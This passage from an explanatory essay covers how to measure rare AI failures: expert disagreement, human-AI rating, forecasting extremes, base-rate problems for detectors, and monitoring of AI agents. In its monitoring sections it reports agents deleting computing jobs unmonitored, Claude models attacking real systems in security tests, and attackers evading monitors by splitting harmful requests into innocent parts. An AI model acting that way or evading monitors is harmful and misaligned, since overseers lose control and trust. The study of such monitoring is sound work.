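The answer key was fairly reliable. Claude Opus judged each action against the rule, and a person who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed verdicts would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%. A few wrong verdicts have little effect when more than half of the actions are violations, but in a record with 1% mistakes they can easily outnumber the real ones. However, three of the six disputes were about actions with no identifiable target, and Ji and colleagues consider the right answer in those cases ambiguous even with the rule.

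### How far do experts agree?

When no rule determines the right answer, researchers usually ask experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences. Their agreement was poor on all eight scales, with reliability scores between 0.087 and 0.295. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor.

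They differed most over replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least over replies about ADHD. On a five-point scale, the average deviation was about 0.60 points for the first two and 0.46 for ADHD, so disagreement rose modestly with the stakes.

The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. One gave 170 replies a 4 out of 5, and another gave 163 of those same replies a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the other was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging their scores gives 3, which neither thought was right. More ratings from the same two people would measure their disagreement more precisely without resolving it.

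Three psychiatrists is a small group, and this kind of reliability score also drops when the replies are similar in quality, because there is less variation to agree about. Experts in other fields have agreed more, though not always by much. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, experts comparing pieces of work agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts agreed on the better of two research reports only 58% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. An AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, though on just ten pairs of reports.

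An AI judge can agree with experts more than they agree with each other, partly because researchers often compare the judge with the experts' average, in which individual quirks partly cancel out. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored advice on ambiguous business problems, and the average correlation between two of them was only 0.158. An AI judge's scores correlated much more strongly with the experts' average. But if all pairs of experts were equally correlated, a seventeenth expert no better than the rest would also correlate more strongly with that average, at about 0.34.

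*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) measures AI judges' agreement as a percentage of the human level. On questions about different cultures, the judges reached 88% when rating how well an answer did its task, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective scales. Even experts' agreement can vary a lot within one task. For replies offering emotional support, *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports agreement between experts ranging from 0.80 on one scale to 0.40 on another.

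Adding more AI judges may only create an appearance of certainty. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared one model's judgements with those of 11 other models and of human experts. When the models compared replies to the same hateful post, the average agreement beyond chance was 0.39 with the other models and 0.11 with the experts. Such gaps can't always be explained by the task being a matter of taste. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts agreed strongly on the overall usefulness of literature reviews, while two AI judges agreed with each other even on qualities where they matched the experts poorly. The paper suggests that both may have favoured polished writing over well-grounded claims. If so, a company that treated agreement between two such judges as ground truth would be recording their shared bias.

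### What AI-assisted rating can add

The main response to these difficulties is to combine human and AI judgement. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) finds that people and AI judges struggle with different cases, and that the cases easy for people but hard for AI are partly predictable. If each can catch the other's mistakes, the two together should judge better than either alone.

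Handing an AI's least confident judgments to people has worked for checking facts. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on 1,918 sentences from AI replies. An AI rater judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for majority votes of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Handing those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found.

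When raters saw the AI's reasoning and conclusion as well as the evidence, they did worse on sentences the AI had got wrong. Once the raters had more practice, the evidence alone no longer made a measurable difference.

Studies of more varied tasks have found smaller gains. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that combining people with AI raised accuracy only from 68.9% for AI alone to 69.3%. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which items those were.

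The largest test had more room for improvement from combining human and AI judgements. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by agents and attempts at deception. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and a Claude Sonnet model 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78.0%, but no practical rule came close. Across 260 combinations of data, models and confidence measures, even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than the better of the two sources alone.

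Assistance also seemed to make people repeat the AI's mistakes. On items the model got wrong, unassisted groups were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups shown an AI's three leading answers. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove the assistance caused these drops, but Jain and colleagues saw the same pattern in an experiment designed to compare forms of help.

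All three studies needed questions with known answers. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose answers were at least 90% accurate and came from experts or curated keys. So they could measure how often a combined system found the answer, but not whether it would help on questions that have no answer for experts to find.

The best accuracy among these results is also too low to measure a rare failure. If reviewers judged an agent's decisions with 91.3% accuracy and the agent got 1% wrong, they would record an error rate of 9.5%, and about 90% of the decisions they marked as mistakes would be correct. Even with 99% accuracy, half would be. Stronger models will probably improve on 91.3%, at least for questions that a search can answer.

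The company's most promising use of an AI assistant is to find missing facts. Before a deletion, the assistant could look up who last used a table and whether a backup exists, then show the engineer what would be deleted. That would also help with unclear instructions, because "this will remove 4,000 customer records" is easier to answer than "are you sure?". To reduce the influence of luck on reviews, the company could show reviewers only the information the agent had when it acted, without the outcome.

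Disagreement about values is different. Jain and colleagues argue that people will have to stay involved because humans are, by definition, more accurate than AI about human preferences. That is a good reason to consult people, but it doesn't help to choose between two people who disagree. Even if a model learned to predict all three psychiatrists' ratings perfectly, someone would still have to decide whose standard to use, and who is entitled to decide is a separate question.

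Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping such disagreements in the data instead of averaging them away. The company could score its agent once by the privacy lawyer's standard and once by the analyst's. A deletion that fails both standards is a mistake whoever is right, while one that passes only the lawyer's shows that the company needs a policy. If the company then decided to delete former customers' records after two years unless an analyst had asked to keep them, the agent could handle the next request by checking two dates.

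## Can forecasts of extreme events be checked, and do AI systems forecast them well?

People who can't measure how often something goes wrong have to act on a forecast. Suppose an agent at the hypothetical company is about to delete data worth $10 million, and a full backup would cost $50,000. The backup is worth the money if there is more than a 0.5% chance that the agent has misunderstood the request. One forecaster puts the chance at 0.1% and another at 1%. Both forecasters expect the deletion to go well, but the average loss without a backup would be $10,000 under the first forecast and $100,000 under the second, so only the second justifies the backup.

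Track records give little help in choosing between the two forecasters. Suppose the first gives a probability of 0.1% and the second 1% on each of 100 independent questions, and none of the events happens. The chance of that is 0.999^100, or 90%, if the first forecaster is right, and 0.99^100, or 37%, if the second is. The evidence therefore favours the first by only about 2.5 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 331 questions without an event, or 33 years if ten questions are resolved each year.

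One bad outcome among the 100 would reverse the evidence, favouring the second forecaster by about 4 to 1. But even if the first forecaster is right, there is nearly a 10% chance of at least one bad outcome.

### How scoring rules treat a miss

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty, which people can average over many questions. Let p be the probability that a forecaster gave an event, and let o be 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The two best-known rules are:

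Brier score = (p − o)²

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Both are "proper", meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they really believe. They differ greatly in how much they penalize a confident forecast that turns out to be wrong.

| Forecast | Brier score if nothing happens | Brier score if the event happens | Logarithmic score if nothing happens | Logarithmic score if the event happens |
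|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| One in a million | almost 0 | 0.999998 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so after a disaster, a forecaster who said "one in a million" scores hardly worse than one who said 1%. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and it is infinite if an event happens that the forecaster called impossible. If the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who always says 0.1% will score less than 1% worse on average than one who always says 1% under the Brier rule, but about 25% worse under the logarithmic rule.

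That makes the logarithmic score much better at detecting tenfold errors, but also very sensitive to single cases. One miss at 0.1% adds as much penalty as about 6,900 correct forecasts at 0.1%, and a mistaken verdict would add the same penalty as a real miss. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces another family of proper scores, designed for very small probabilities such as a language model's chance of producing a specific harmful output. A better score makes fuller use of the events that occur, but it can't make up for a lack of events.

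### Judging forecasts after a disaster

In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. Prosecutors put a group of scientists on trial for failing to warn the public, and in 2012 a court sentenced six of them and a government official to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case to illustrate what happens when people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe. Always predicting a catastrophe becomes a good strategy, because nobody counts the false alarms. An honest forecaster who gives an unlikely event a low probability will look foolish whenever it happens.

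They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each partly predictable and partly random. One forecaster made the best possible prediction every time. Another, the "extremist", always added the same large amount to that prediction. Across all outcomes, the extremist's average squared error was about ten times as large (6.96 compared with 0.67). But among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average of 1.61 compared with 2.12. The effect disappears when events are highly predictable, because the good forecaster can then predict the extremes. It is strongest for hard-to-predict events, which are often the ones people most want to be warned about.

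The bias can arise without anyone cheating. In an example from *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), a shop sells out of strawberries by midday and someone asks whether the forecast was good. Even if the shop's forecasts are right on average, they will tend to look too low on days that people choose to check because demand was unusually high. Similarly, if the company reviewed only the forecasts for deletions that went wrong, it would trust whoever had warned against every deletion.

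### Scoring only the extremes

The standard remedy is to include every case but score only the part of each forecast that concerns extremes. This requires a forecast that gives a probability for every possible outcome, such as every temperature a city might reach tomorrow. The scorer chooses a threshold t, say 40°C, and calculates

weighted score = ∫ from t to ∞ of (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, y is the actual temperature, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y was at most z and 0 otherwise. In effect, this adds up the Brier scores for "will it exceed this temperature?" at every threshold from 40°C up. False alarms count against the forecaster, because any probability put above 40°C adds to the penalty even if the day turns out cool. On a score like this, the extremist in Lerch and colleagues' simulation got 0.575, far worse than the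 good forecaster's 0.018.

However, if no day in the sample exceeds the threshold, the best score goes to the forecaster who gave the lowest probability to exceeding it. Likewise, after 100 questions without an event, the forecaster who said 0.1% is ahead, and one who had said zero would be further ahead. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighted scores were generally not much better than ordinary ones at identifying the better forecast. At very extreme thresholds, any advantage disappeared if the better forecast gave more probability to extremes.

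Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved a more basic limitation: even a proper score applied to the whole distribution can fail to detect arbitrarily large differences in how likely forecasts make extreme outcomes. For example, if a perfectly accurate forecast of losses is mixed with a second forecast in which enormous losses are far more likely, and the second has a weight of one in a billion, the average score barely changes. But for large enough losses, nearly all the probability comes from the second forecast, so the mixture is badly wrong about the worst cases.

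### Can AI models forecast record-breaking weather?

Weather is probably the best subject for testing forecasts of extremes, because forecasters find out what happened within days, at thousands of locations. Traditional models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, while AI models learn from several decades of past weather. Record-breaking weather therefore tests whether AI models can forecast events more extreme than any in their training data for that location.

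In April 2026, the AI models appeared to fail this test. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They counted a record whenever a square of a global grid was hotter, colder or windier than it had ever been in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. This gave 162,751 heat records for 2020, though a single heatwave can produce many of them.

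Most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES across all days, but HRES did better on the records at almost every lead time. The AI models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme weather in their training data.

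Experiments from 2025 supported the same conclusion. Researchers removed the strongest tropical cyclones from the training data of another AI model, FourCastNet, and retrained it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model forecasts such storms substantially better when its training data includes them. But they also cite GraphCast's successful prediction of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024. A model may be able to forecast a local record if it has learned from similar weather elsewhere.

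The main objection to the April study is that developers had trained the AI models to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, the average is 39°C, which is three degrees too low whenever the hotter outcome occurs. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it may predict 42°C. Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and ran checks that counted false alarms or selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, and HRES still performed better. But those checks still compared a forecast of the average with a forecast of one possible outcome.

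*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models after converting each one's single forecasts into probabilities in the same way. GraphCast and Fuxi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds. The conversion used the same data as the scoring, so the results show how much information the forecasts contained, not how well a weather service could have used it at the time.

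Newer AI models avoid the conversion by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these models with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. The table gives the results for heat records. The improvement in Brier score is for forecasts three days ahead, and the other column covers forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead.

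| System | Improvement in Brier score | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | baseline | 39–45% |
| The same ensemble with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% |

On 19 July 2022, London broke its July heat record. Both 36 and 12 hours beforehand, every forecast in the physics-based ensemble was too low, while the AI models gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. The AI models' probabilities were also about right overall. Records happened roughly as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted, but 48% more often than the physics-based ensemble predicted.

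### Beyond the record

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) raised the threshold above the old records in steps scaled to how much each place's extremes normally vary. In forecasts of heat two days ahead, four AI ensembles had weighted scores 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble when the threshold was the old record, and 55% to 62% better when it was two standard deviations higher.

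Much of the AI models' advantage came from cases where no such heat occurred, so it is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it looks. At the most extreme threshold, the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it happened, and the AI models scored better mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. There were only 28 cases where the heat did occur, counting each grid square and time separately, and three of the four AI models scored worse than the physics-based ensemble on those. For extreme cold, all four scored better than the ensemble on the 203 cases where it occurred. Results for wind were mixed.

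The evidence on cyclones also depends on what researchers measure. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but worse when a storm made a rare sudden turn. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer ensemble models on 178 cyclones. The two that weather services can run on live data outperformed the physics-based ensemble in several respects, and their relative advantage was larger near cyclones than globally.

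Developers can train a model specifically to give reliable probabilities for extreme events. In experiments with British wind speeds, *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) found that putting more weight on extremes during training made the probabilities for very strong winds more reliable but those for ordinary winds less reliable.

### Which records really happened?

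Even in weather, the record used to check forecasts is uncertain. Most of these studies use a reconstruction, which combines measurements with a model that fills the gaps between them. Wessel and colleagues compared two widely used reconstructions for 2022. One contained 622,799 cases of record heat and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

The choice of reconstruction affected which system scored better. The AI models clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when Wessel and colleagues used the reconstruction that matched the models' later training. With the other reconstruction, the result depended on the measure and the time of day, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for three-day forecasts of records. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same problem when they revisited the older, single-forecast models. For temperature records, the AI models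 had smaller errors than HRES against one reconstruction, but HRES had the smallest errors against the other. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models against both.

Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at three days ahead and 19% better at three and a half days ahead. Still, about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, and 62% to 63% were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based one. This may be partly because a forecast for a whole grid square can't match every thermometer inside it.

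On balance, the newer evidence favours the AI models for record heat and shows they can give useful probabilities for local weather more extreme than any in the historical record. That weakens the argument that AI systems must fail on rare cases. But weather forecasters can check independent measurements when two accounts of what happened disagree, while the company has no such measurement of what an engineer meant.

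### Language models and runaway growth

Language models can forecast many things besides weather, and more capable models usually do better. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports an exception for quantities that grow faster and faster until something suddenly stops them.

One of their tests used Freeciv, a strategy game in which AI players build rival empires. The researchers froze each game partway through and asked up to 28 language models to predict quantities such as the later size of a player's treasury. The models gave five percentiles for each quantity, from the 10th to the 90th. More capable models tended to make better predictions about the nearest points in the game (a rank correlation of +0.67 between capability and forecast quality) but worse predictions about the most distant ones (−0.42).

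Simulated epidemics helped show why. Infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down, and the models were given only the data from the rising part. The correlation was −0.62, but it became +0.61 when the researchers replaced exponential growth with steady growth and kept the sudden drop. More capable models detected the exponential trend better and extended it further. Their 90th-percentile forecasts rose with the trend while their 10th-percentile forecasts hardly moved, so when growth stopped, their upper estimates were much too high.

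The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation. The researchers had chosen those episodes because a trend broke, which could have created a version of the forecaster's dilemma, so they also tested the models on American measles data from every season between 1928 and 1962. On these data, more capable models did better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

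Telling the models what the data described didn't reliably improve their forecasts. Naming the country behind the COVID-19 figures restored the usual advantage of more capable models, but identifying the hyperinflation data made no difference. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices in 1980s Brazil, but it still followed the trend and gave a median forecast about seven million times too high.

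Yes-or-no questions hid the problem. In the Freeciv games, more capable models had better Brier scores (+0.45) even at the distance where their full forecasts were worse. If the question is whether cases will exceed 10,000, an upper estimate of 50 million is scored the same as one of 50,000. Merrill and colleagues point out that existing forecasting benchmarks for language models use only yes-or-no questions and so would not detect the failure.

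Newer models may forecast better than those in this study, which came out in May. The study also covers outcomes to which a model assigns a probability of about 10%, far above the 0.1% that matters for the $10 million deletion. To check whether events given a 0.1% chance happen about once in 1,000 times, researchers would need at least hundreds of independent questions at that level. Simulated worlds could help, because researchers could restart the same game thousands of times and count how often an unlikely event follows. They would still have to show that a model that forecasts accurately in Freeciv also does so for databases.

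### Taleb and Tetlock

People have long disagreed about whether skill at forecasting ordinary questions carries over to extreme risks. Philip Tetlock is a psychologist known for his research on "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on short-term questions. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, thinks such records are weak evidence of skill at forecasting the risks that matter most.

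Taleb and Tetlock agree on part of the problem. Their 2013 paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguishes a yes-or-no bet from an exposure, where the loss depends on how severe the event is. Most real risks are exposures, which are far more vulnerable than yes-or-no bets to extreme events and model errors.

For example, two forecasters might agree that there is a 1% chance of losing more than $1 million. They also agree that the chance of such a loss exceeding x million dollars is (1/x)^α, but one thinks α is 1.5 and the other thinks it is 1.1. Losses above $1 million would then average α/(α − 1) million dollars, which is $3 million for the first forecaster and $11 million for the second. Both would get the same score for predicting whether the loss exceeds $1 million. They would have to see many losses that large to tell who was right, because the first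 expects about 3% of them to exceed $10 million and the second expects about 8%.

Taleb concludes that a good record on yes-or-no questions doesn't show that someone understands extreme risks, and in some circumstances may be a bad sign. Tetlock accepts that methods for improving ordinary forecasts probably help less as events become rarer. But he replies that relying on precaution still requires judging probabilities. A company that pays to back up its customer database but not its temporary tables has made a judgement about probabilities, even if nobody wrote it down.

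The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to connect forecasts of short-term events with forecasts of threats to humanity. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts in relevant fields about both. Longterm Wiki gives the median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 as 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, and notes that debate did little to narrow the gap. About 112 independent questions would have to pass without an event to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1, but there is only one such question, and no one could score it if extinction occurred.

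By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, on subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. The experts did better on AI progress, giving the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters, according to Longterm Wiki. This is some reason to take the experts' views on AI more seriously, but foreseeing rapid progress doesn't mean they know whether AI will kill everyone.

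Taleb seems right that the skill doesn't carry over automatically. Merrill and colleagues' results support him, since the same language models looked better on yes-or-no questions and worse on open-ended quantities. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, from Tetlock's side of the debate, proposes tournaments to forecast short-term events that might lead to a catastrophe, because people can check those forecasts. This helps only if the events are precursors and people can learn from them how they might reduce the risk. The company's forecasters could start by predicting how many wrong deletions engineers will have to reverse from backups next year.

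## Why are most alarms about rare events false?

The hypothetical company could try to catch unclear deletions before they run. Suppose it installs a detector that flags 18 of the 20 unclear deletions a year and only 1% of the other 999,980 actions. That 1% is about 10,000 false flags, so the company would get about 10,018 flags a year, and only about one in 557 would be for an unclear deletion.

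### Calculating precision

Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be real events. Let b be the base rate, d the share of real events that the detector flags, and f the false alarm rate. Correct flags then make up b × d of all actions and false alarms make up (1 − b) × f, which gives

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. For the company, b is 0.00002, d is 0.9 and f is 0.01, so the precision is 0.18%.

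A flag raises the chance that an action is an unclear deletion about 90-fold, from one in 50,000 to one in 557. Nearly all flags are still false because the chance was so small to begin with. People who hear that a detector is "99% accurate" and forget how rare the event is commit the base-rate fallacy.

Catching the last two deletions would hardly help, because only one flag in 501 would then be real. To make half the flags real, the company would have to cut false alarms to 18 a year, a rate of about one in 56,000. Even at the error rates Anthropic reported for auto mode on ordinary traffic (0.4% false alarms and 17% misses), the company would get about 4,000 false alarms and 17 real flags.

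These figures count every unclear deletion as a real event. If the company cares only about the unclear deletions its agents get wrong, and the agents get 1% of them wrong, one such event happens every five years. The detector would produce about 50,000 false alarms in that time.

### Intrusion detection

Axelsson (1999) gave the first full statement of this problem in computer security, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Intrusion detection software searches a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. To show how easily people misjudge such alarms, Axelsson first describes a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

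The paper then describes a hypothetical small network with a couple of dozen users and a single security officer, who probably has other duties. The network produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each affects ten records. So 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, the same base rate as for the company's unclear deletions. The table applies the formula to this network.

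| False alarm rate | Precision if the detector flags every intrusion record | Precision if it flags 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 67% | 58% |

Reducing false alarms matters far more here than catching the remaining 30% of intrusions. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector would need a false alarm rate of around one in 100,000, and doubted this was attainable.

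A fuller version from 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, compares that requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so only between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be real. The best detectors came close to the requirement, but Axelsson suspected that one major test made its detectors look better than they were, because the harmless traffic used for scoring resembled the traffic used for training. Those detectors also caught far fewer of the attacks that were new to them.

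Axelsson had no measurements of how often intrusions occur and assumed two a day. Whatever the true number, people should compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events they expect. A rate of "only 1%" doesn't show how the two compare.

### Why good test scores mislead

A detector that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.998% of the company's actions, so accuracy is a poor measure. Researchers often report precision instead, but a test set usually contains far more failures than real use does, which makes precision look higher than it would be in practice.

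In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied silent failures, in which an agent stops before finishing its task but raises no error and gives a fluent reply. Their agents served simulated airline and retail customers. Their detector measured how far each run differed from successful ones, using the model's internal activity, the text it wrote and any errors from its tools. At a 10% false alarm rate, it flagged 63.2% of the failed runs.

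Of the 165 runs in this test, 144 had failed, and 97.8% of the flags were correct. Naagarajan and Streif then calculated the precision for more realistic failure rates. The table adds the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision with recall, the share of real events flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Share of runs that fail | Detector's precision | Detector's F1 | F1 for flagging every run |
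|---|---|---|---|
| 87% (the test set) | 0.978 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The detector is equally good at telling failures from successes in all three rows, and its precision falls only because there are fewer failures. On the test set, a program that flagged every run without reading it would have had a better F1 score than the detector. Halving the false alarm rate to 5% would raise precision to only 0.10 when 1% of runs fail, and the detector would then catch 57.6% of failures.

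In the same study, an AI judge flagged almost every run in a larger set, rating 640 of 660 as certain failures, including all 64 that had succeeded. Because most runs had failed, 90% of these verdicts were correct. But all 20 runs the judge cleared had also failed.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids F1 for this reason. It reports how much harm a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless transcripts. This measure doesn't change with the base rate, so it compares monitors more fairly, but a company with a million harmless transcripts would still face up to 100,000 false alarms at that limit.

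Pramod and colleagues also give a monitor credit only if it first flags the agent after the first harmful step and before the agent completes the harm, because nobody can recall data that an agent has already sent out. Monitors that looked good on ordinary measures often flagged at the wrong time when an attacker had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. A correct flag that comes a minute after an irreversible deletion is useful only as a record.

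### What developers' own monitors find

AI companies have begun to publish figures from monitoring their own staff's AI agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* describes an AI monitor that covers at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produces for more than 90% of employees. The monitor produced about 10,000 flags a week. A second model filtered out common kinds of false alarm, and another tool summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week. Neither the monitor nor employees found any action that would have contributed significantly to serious sabotage.

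The monitor caught 91% of 187 subtle synthetic attacks in an early test. But Anthropic had not tested the filter, so nobody knew how many real cases the whole process would discard.

By August the researchers were reading about 50 cases a week, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next report. Monitors read all the traffic from some kinds of agent work but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic, and the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. A monitor that catches 90% of the events in the traffic it reads would find fewer than one in 500 of the events there. The commentary also describes a separate incident in which an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, and people found out because the jobs were gone.

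Anthropic ran a much larger search after learning that Claude models had attacked real systems during security tests. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the search ended with four incidents, one for every 2.3 million flagged. The company already knew about all four, but an earlier search had missed one of them because it was narrowed to about 141,000 transcripts to reduce the number of cases to read.

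By contrast, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system, and none at the highest level. That is fewer than one moderate alert in 10,000 sessions, so a modern AI monitor can be selective enough to approach the rates that Axelsson thought so difficult to achieve. However, we can't tell from the small number of alerts how much the monitor missed. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which is reassuring, but it may have missed others that employees didn't notice either.

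### Unusual actions and harmful ones

Axelsson divides intrusion detection into signature detection, which looks for known kinds of attack, and anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual as suspect. Anomaly detection is attractive for rare decisions because it needs no examples of failure. Naagarajan and Streif's anomaly detector, for example, uses only successful runs as its reference.

But an unusual action needn't be harmful. Suppose one in 1,000 of the company's harmless actions is unusual, perhaps because an engineer is trying out a new tool or archiving a whole year's records. That gives about 1,000 unusual but harmless actions a year. A detector that measured unusualness perfectly would flag all of them, and even if it also flagged all 20 unclear deletions, only one flag in 51 would be real. Measuring unusualness better wouldn't help, because the harmless actions it flagged really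 would be unusual.

Harmful actions can also look normal. Naagarajan and Streif found cases where an agent tried to change an order using a made-up order number. The text looked like any other request, but the model's internal activity was unusual.

Behavior can look unusual for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. When Naagarajan and Streif had a different model play the customers, the text signal's score fell from 0.805 to 0.547, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The signal from internal activity held up. They also found that a reference built from one version of an agent worked slightly less well after they changed the agent's settings, until they recalibrated the reference.

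Anomaly detection is more promising as a way to decide what people should read first. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that compares groups of runs, such as different models attempting the same tasks, and shows reviewers the kinds of action that set one group apart. In three tests, reviewers using it reached a confirmed problem within four actions, with 6 to 23 times less effort than random sampling. Those figures imply that random sampling would have found a problem within about 90 actions, so the problems weren't very rare. If one action in 50,000 were an unclear deletion, the company would still have to read about 2,200 actions to find each one, even with a 23-fold reduction in effort.

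### A second check

Two-stage systems like Anthropic's can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a second detector checks the 10,018 flags and keeps 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. About 16 real flags and 100 false ones would remain, so about one in seven would be real. A third check of the same quality would leave about 15 real flags and one false one.

This works only if the checks make their mistakes independently. Suppose 1,000 of the first detector's false alarms are deletions that an engineer approved in a meeting, which neither detector could know about. The second detector would probably flag all of those too, leaving about 1,090 false alarms in total, and only one flag in 68 would be real. A third detector with the same information wouldn't remove those 1,000 either. Finding out whether an engineer approved the deletion would remove them, so it is a better second check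 than another detector reading the same text.

Each extra check also discards some real events. The company could avoid this by running two detectors side by side and flagging an action if either one detects a problem, but that would produce more false alarms. The benefit again depends on how independent the detectors' misses are. In Naagarajan and Streif's test, the detector based on internal activity missed 64 of the 144 failures and the one based on text missed 54. If their misses had been independent, about 24 failures would have escaped both detectors, but 36 did.

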